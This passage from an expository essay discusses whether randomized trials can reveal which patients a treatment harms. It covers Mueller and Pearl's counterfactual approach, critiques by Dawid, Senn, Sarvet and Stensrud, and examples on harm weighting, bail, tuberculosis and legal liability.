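To save the most lives, they should therefore treat everyone in subgroups where the average effect is positive. If doses are scarce, they should start with the subgroups where the effect is largest. No other rule that uses the same information leads to more survivors. In populations A and B, where the drug raises survival from 40% to 60%, following this rule means treating everyone.

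### Giving harm extra weight

Some doctors interpret "first, do no harm" to mean that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Suppose a doctor scores a drug as the share of patients it helps minus w times the share it harms. With w = 2, the drug scores 0.20 − 2 × 0 = 0.20 in population A and 0.50 − 2 × 0.30 = −0.10 in population B. She should use it in A and withhold it in B, but the two trials have identical results.

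Since the share helped equals the average effect plus the share harmed,

$$\text{score} = (p_1 - p_0) - (w-1) \times \text{share harmed}$$

If w = 1, the score doesn't depend on the unknown share. If w = 2, the score could be anywhere from −0.20 to +0.20, because the drug may harm between 0% and 40% of patients. But if w is at most 1.5, the score can't fall below zero, so the trial data are enough to answer the question.

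When the range includes both positive and negative scores, the doctor needs a further rule. With w = 1.8, for example, the score lies between −0.12 and +0.20. A doctor who guards against the lowest possible score would withhold the drug, since withholding scores zero and treating could score −0.12. A doctor who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would give it, because she could lose at most 0.12 by treating but up to 0.20 by withholding it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, note that more data will not generally bring such rules into agreement.

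A trial is enough for some scoring systems that do refer to response types. Let g be the gain from treating a patient of each type. The pairing drops out exactly when

$$g(\text{helped}) + g(\text{harmed}) = g(\text{survives either way}) + g(\text{dies either way})$$

Li and Pearl call this condition gain equality. It works because it keeps the score the same when equal shares of patients move from the two "either way" types to the other two, a change that a trial can't detect. Suppose a drug's side effects reduce every treated patient's gain by 0.05. The gains on the left are then 0.95 and −1.05, and both gains on the right are −0.05, so each side adds up to −0.10. If harm counts double and there are no side effects, the left side is −1 and the right side is 0.

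### The same trial results for women and men

Mueller and Pearl (2022) propose in *Personalized Decision Making* that patients should know their chances of being helped and harmed, in addition to the average effect. They narrow the range of possible values for these chances by combining a trial with records of people who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment. In their invented example, a drug for a deadly disease has almost identical trial results in women and men, but the records differ.

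| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survive with the drug | 48.9% | 49% |
| Trial: survive without it | 21% | 21% |
| Records: chose the drug and survived | 378 of 1,400 | 980 of 1,400 |
| Records: went without and survived | 420 of 600 | 420 of 600 |
| Share helped | 27.9% | 49% |
| Share harmed | 0% | 21% |

The men's figures follow from the same reasoning as in the lawsuit over Mr. A. According to the trial, 21% of the 2,000 men in the records, or 420, would survive if nobody took the drug. The men who went without the drug and survived make up all 420, so every man who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug therefore saved all 980 men who took it and lived, which is 49% of the 2,000.

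If all the men took the drug, 49%, or 980, would survive. Among the men who chose the drug, 980 already survived, so every man who went without it would have died on it. The drug would therefore have killed the 420 who survived without it, or 21% of the men.

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has a difficult decision. They also criticize the "number needed to treat", which doctors usually calculate as one divided by the average effect. For men this is 1/0.28, or about 3.6 men treated for each additional survivor. Because the drug saves 49% of men, Mueller and Pearl would say doctors need to treat only about two to prevent one death. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one leaves out the men the drug kills.

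*Personalized and Situation-Specific Decision Making* (Mueller, 2025) applies the approach to real data from Project STAR, the Tennessee trial of small classes, and from schools outside the trial.

### Dawid and Senn's reply

Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's analysis of personalized medicine "utterly meaningless". Part of the objection is Dawid's general view that potential outcomes are unnecessary, but the reply also contains more specific arguments.

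The main objection is that giving extra weight to harm can lead to more deaths. Suppose a doctor gives harm three times the weight of benefit. For the men, the benefit of 0.49 is less than the weighted harm of 3 × 0.21 = 0.63, so she withholds the drug. Only 21% of her male patients then survive, compared with 49% if she had prescribed it. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical. Their argument should persuade anyone who wants to save as many people as possible. It doesn't refute a doctor who gives extra weight to deaths she causes, because she has already accepted that she may save fewer people.

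They also argue that knowing the shares helped and harmed doesn't tell a doctor what to do, because she still has to decide how to weigh harm against benefit. And they doubt that anyone could know the shares, since the calculation assumes that the trial and the records describe the same kind of people.

Dawid and Senn support this doubt with the TARGET study of arthritis drugs. Some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts still differed in important ways at the start, and the outcomes of those who took lumiracoxib differed too. A trial and a survey of people who bought a drug are likely to differ much more.

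The men's result is very sensitive to this problem. Suppose the men in the records were less ill than those in the trial, so that 70% of them would survive with the drug and 42% without it. The average effect would still be 28 points, and the records would be the same, but the drug might harm nobody.

Mueller and Pearl acknowledge in a footnote that trials recruit selectively and that taking part can affect patients' responses, so trialists report only the difference between the arms. We can redo the calculation on the weaker assumption that this difference also applies to the people in the records, even if the two survival rates do not. Anyone the drug helps would live with it and die without it, so in the records that person either took the drug and lived or went without it and died.

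- **Women:** 378 + 180 = 558 women fit that description, or 27.9% of the 2,000. The average effect is also 27.9 points, so the drug must help all of them and harm nobody.
- **Men:** 980 + 180 = 1,160 men fit it, or 58%. The drug helps at most 58% of men and has an average effect of 28 points, so it harms at most 30%. It may harm nobody.

The reassuring conclusion about women still holds under the weaker assumption, but the alarming one about men doesn't. Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data*, later added their own restriction on the data a trial provides.

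### Asking patients what they would choose

Mueller and Pearl defended their counterfactual approach in a commentary on Sarvet and Stensrud's article. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, quote them as calling it "vital for effective decision-making policies". Their evidence is that the drug kills some men, which someone who looks only at averages would not notice because the average effect is positive.

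Sarvet and Stensrud reply that this comparison is unfair, because only the counterfactual analysis uses the records. The records also show what each man chose, and his choice is a fact about him before treatment, like the doctor's note in the earlier experiment. Combining the trial with the records gives ordinary survival rates for each group:

| Man's own choice | Share of men | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Average effect |
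|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would take it | 70% | 70% | 0% | +70 points |
| Would not take it | 30% | 0% | 70% | −70 points |

The harm now shows up as a negative average effect in a group that doctors can identify by asking men whether they would choose the drug. If doctors give the drug only to the men who would choose it, 70% of all men survive, compared with 49% if everyone takes it. This rule uses no information about how each man's two outcomes pair up. It does assume that the trial and the records describe the same kind of men, and that asking men about their choices doesn't make those choices less informative.

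Sarvet and Stensrud consider two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome. They prove that a trial combined with records can establish that the treatment harms someone if and only if it can establish that the average effect is negative among those who would choose the treatment or among those who would not. They conclude that counterfactual logic is "entirely unnecessary" for detecting harm.

Their theorem is about whether the data prove any harm, so it doesn't cover how a doctor should weigh possible harm. In the trials of populations A and B, neither kind of analysis detects harm, but a doctor who gives harm double weight would still want to know which population she was treating.

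### Two meanings of harm

Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish two definitions of harm. A treatment does counterfactual harm to a patient if the patient's outcome is worse than it would have been without the treatment. It does interventionist harm if the patient's expected outcome, given what the doctor can know beforehand, is worse with the treatment than without it.

In population B, the drug does counterfactual harm to 30% of patients but interventionist harm to none, because as far as anyone can tell it raises each patient's chance of survival from 40% to 60%. If a doctor gives a patient a treatment that lowers the chance of survival from 60% to 40%, and the patient lives, the treatment has done interventionist harm but no counterfactual harm.

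Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medical ethics often uses the interventionist meaning. Doctors must not impose undue risks, and they meet this duty by following an accepted standard of care. Regulators may accept a new treatment because a trial finds it no worse than the old one on average. The new treatment could still harm some patients and help equally many others, as in Pearl's second model, but doctors who prescribe it are following the standard of care.

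They also warn that if policymakers optimize a counterfactual measure, more people will generally die. If doctors withheld the drug from 1,000 patients in population B, 400 would survive instead of 600, because the 300 people the drug would have killed would live but the 500 it would have saved would die. Nobody could tell afterwards who belonged to either group, so nobody could check directly whether the policy had achieved its aim.

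### Russian roulette and bail

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil have argued that giving extra weight to harm can lead to absurd advice. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes Gelman and Mikhaeil's example, in which someone has to play Russian roulette with one bullet and can use a gun with either six chambers or seven. The seven-chamber gun is obviously better.

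Suppose we treat the six-chamber gun as the default and give each life saved by switching to the seven-chamber gun half the weight of each life lost. If a player's outcomes with the two guns are independent, switching saves 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 of players and kills 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The score for switching is ½ × 6/42 − 5/42 = −2/42, so under this rule we would keep the six-chamber gun.

Koch and colleagues apply the numbers from the roulette example to a judge who can release people before trial or demand cash bail. If 5/6 of those released and 6/7 of those on bail avoid a new arrest, bail prevents an arrest for 6/42 of people and causes one for 5/42. A judge might reasonably consider it worse for the state to cause an arrest by coercion than to fail to prevent one. The weights are the same as in the roulette example, but the advice to release people does not seem absurd.

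They also prove that such preferences are consistent with the standard axioms of rational choice if the objects of choice are full sets of potential outcomes. The same preferences can violate the axioms if we look only at the outcomes that actually occur. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show how each individual's two outcomes are paired, and both examples assume that the outcomes are independent.

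### Going round in circles with three treatments

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different problem that arises with more than two treatments. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis can have six outcomes, ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Outcomes, with their ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
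| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose doctors switch to a new treatment whenever it helps at least as many patients as it harms. Trials would show that strong antibiotics give a better outcome than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so doctors switch. Weak antibiotics give a better outcome than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so they switch again. But no treatment gives a better outcome than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients, so they switch back to no treatment, where they started.

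This happens because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Saving a patient from death counts as much as sparing a cured patient some nausea. If we instead give each outcome a value and compare the averages, the treatments can't form a circle, because numbers can always be put in order. The best choice still depends heavily on the values. Sawant and Stensrud find that strong antibiotics are best with one plausible set of values, and no treatment is best with another. They conclude that counterfactual harm, as researchers usually define it, is a poor guide to decisions when there are more than two possible outcomes.

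The example is a good argument against choosing treatments by how many patients would do better on each, but it doesn't rule out every counterfactual approach. Koch and colleagues agree that circles can arise when a treatment's value depends on which alternative it is compared with. Doctors could instead give each treatment a single score based on a patient's outcomes under all three. These scores can't form a circle either, although removing one treatment could change the order of the other two.

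### Harm along one pathway

A treatment can also harm a patient in one way and help in another. *Path-specific harm decomposition* separates the harm a treatment does directly from the harm it does through intermediate changes, such as side effects. In its example, the population is split equally between two groups. Suppose the drug affects survival both directly and by changing blood pressure.

| | Without the drug | With the drug, blood pressure as it would be without it | With the drug |
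|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | survives | dies | survives |
| Group 2 | dies | survives | dies |

The drug harms nobody overall, since everyone has the same outcome with it as without it. But its direct action harms everyone in group 1, and its effect on blood pressure harms everyone in group 2. In each group, the other pathway cancels the harm.

A doctor choosing whether to prescribe this drug needs only the first and last columns. The middle column matters to a company considering a version without the effect on blood pressure, because that version would kill group 1 and save group 2. But the company could measure the new version's survival rate directly in a trial. The paper's bounds instead rest on an assumption that links outcomes under different treatments, the kind of assumption that Richardson and Robins call untestable.

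### Which decisions depend on the pairing?

Choosing a treatment for one patient usually doesn't depend on knowing what would happen to that patient under each option. Wu and Wang similarly write that quantities based on the joint distribution need not improve a decision that can be framed in terms of marginal distributions. The exception is a patient who would rather die of the disease than of the drug. Her doctor can tell her the largest share of patients the drug could be killing, which may be small enough for her to decide.

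Informed consent is a harder case. Mueller and Pearl imagine a drug that relieves pain, in a trial where 10% of patients die in each arm. The drug may affect nobody's survival, or it may save up to 10% of patients and kill equally many. They expect the second possibility to frighten patients who don't badly need the pain relief. It need not frighten a patient who cares only about surviving and avoiding pain, since her chance of death is 10% either way. But a doctor who told her "this drug won't kill you" would be claiming more than the trial showed.

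The pairing would also matter if the patient had some reason to think the drug would not harm her, such as a relative who took it safely. Suppose the drug saves 10% of patients and kills 10%, while the other 80% survive either way. If she could rule out being harmed, her chance of survival would be 100% with the drug and 80/90, or 89%, without it. If the drug affected nobody, her relative's experience would make no difference to her choice.

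For the same reason, the pairing matters to anyone deciding whether to look for a test that predicts who will benefit. In population A, a perfect test could not raise survival above the 60% that doctors achieve by treating everyone, but in population B it could raise survival to 90%, because doctors could avoid giving the drug to the 30% it kills. The potential value of the research therefore depends on the share harmed, even for a funder who cares only about the number of survivors. Once researchers have a candidate test, they can check it with an ordinary trial.

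Drug approval normally depends on comparing outcomes between the two arms of a trial. A regulator who gives extra weight to deaths caused by the drug would need to know more, but bounds on the number of those deaths may be enough. In the earlier example where survival rises from 98% to 99%, the score that counts harm twice is between 0 and 0.01, so approving the drug is at least as good as rejecting it, however patients' outcomes with and without the drug are paired. If survival rises from 40% to 60%, this regulator can't tell from the trial whether to approve the drug.

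Liability depends most directly on the pairing, because a court asks whether the patient would have been unharmed "but for" the treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud suggest that US malpractice law can do without counterfactuals. On one reading of the case law, a doctor is liable only if the patient was certain to be harmed with the treatment and certain to be fine without it, and survival rates alone can show that. This approach doesn't work for courts that ask whether the treatment more likely than not caused the injury. The data may still show that this probability is above one half, or below it, whatever the pairing, but for Joe's family the trial data are consistent with any probability from 0 to 100%.
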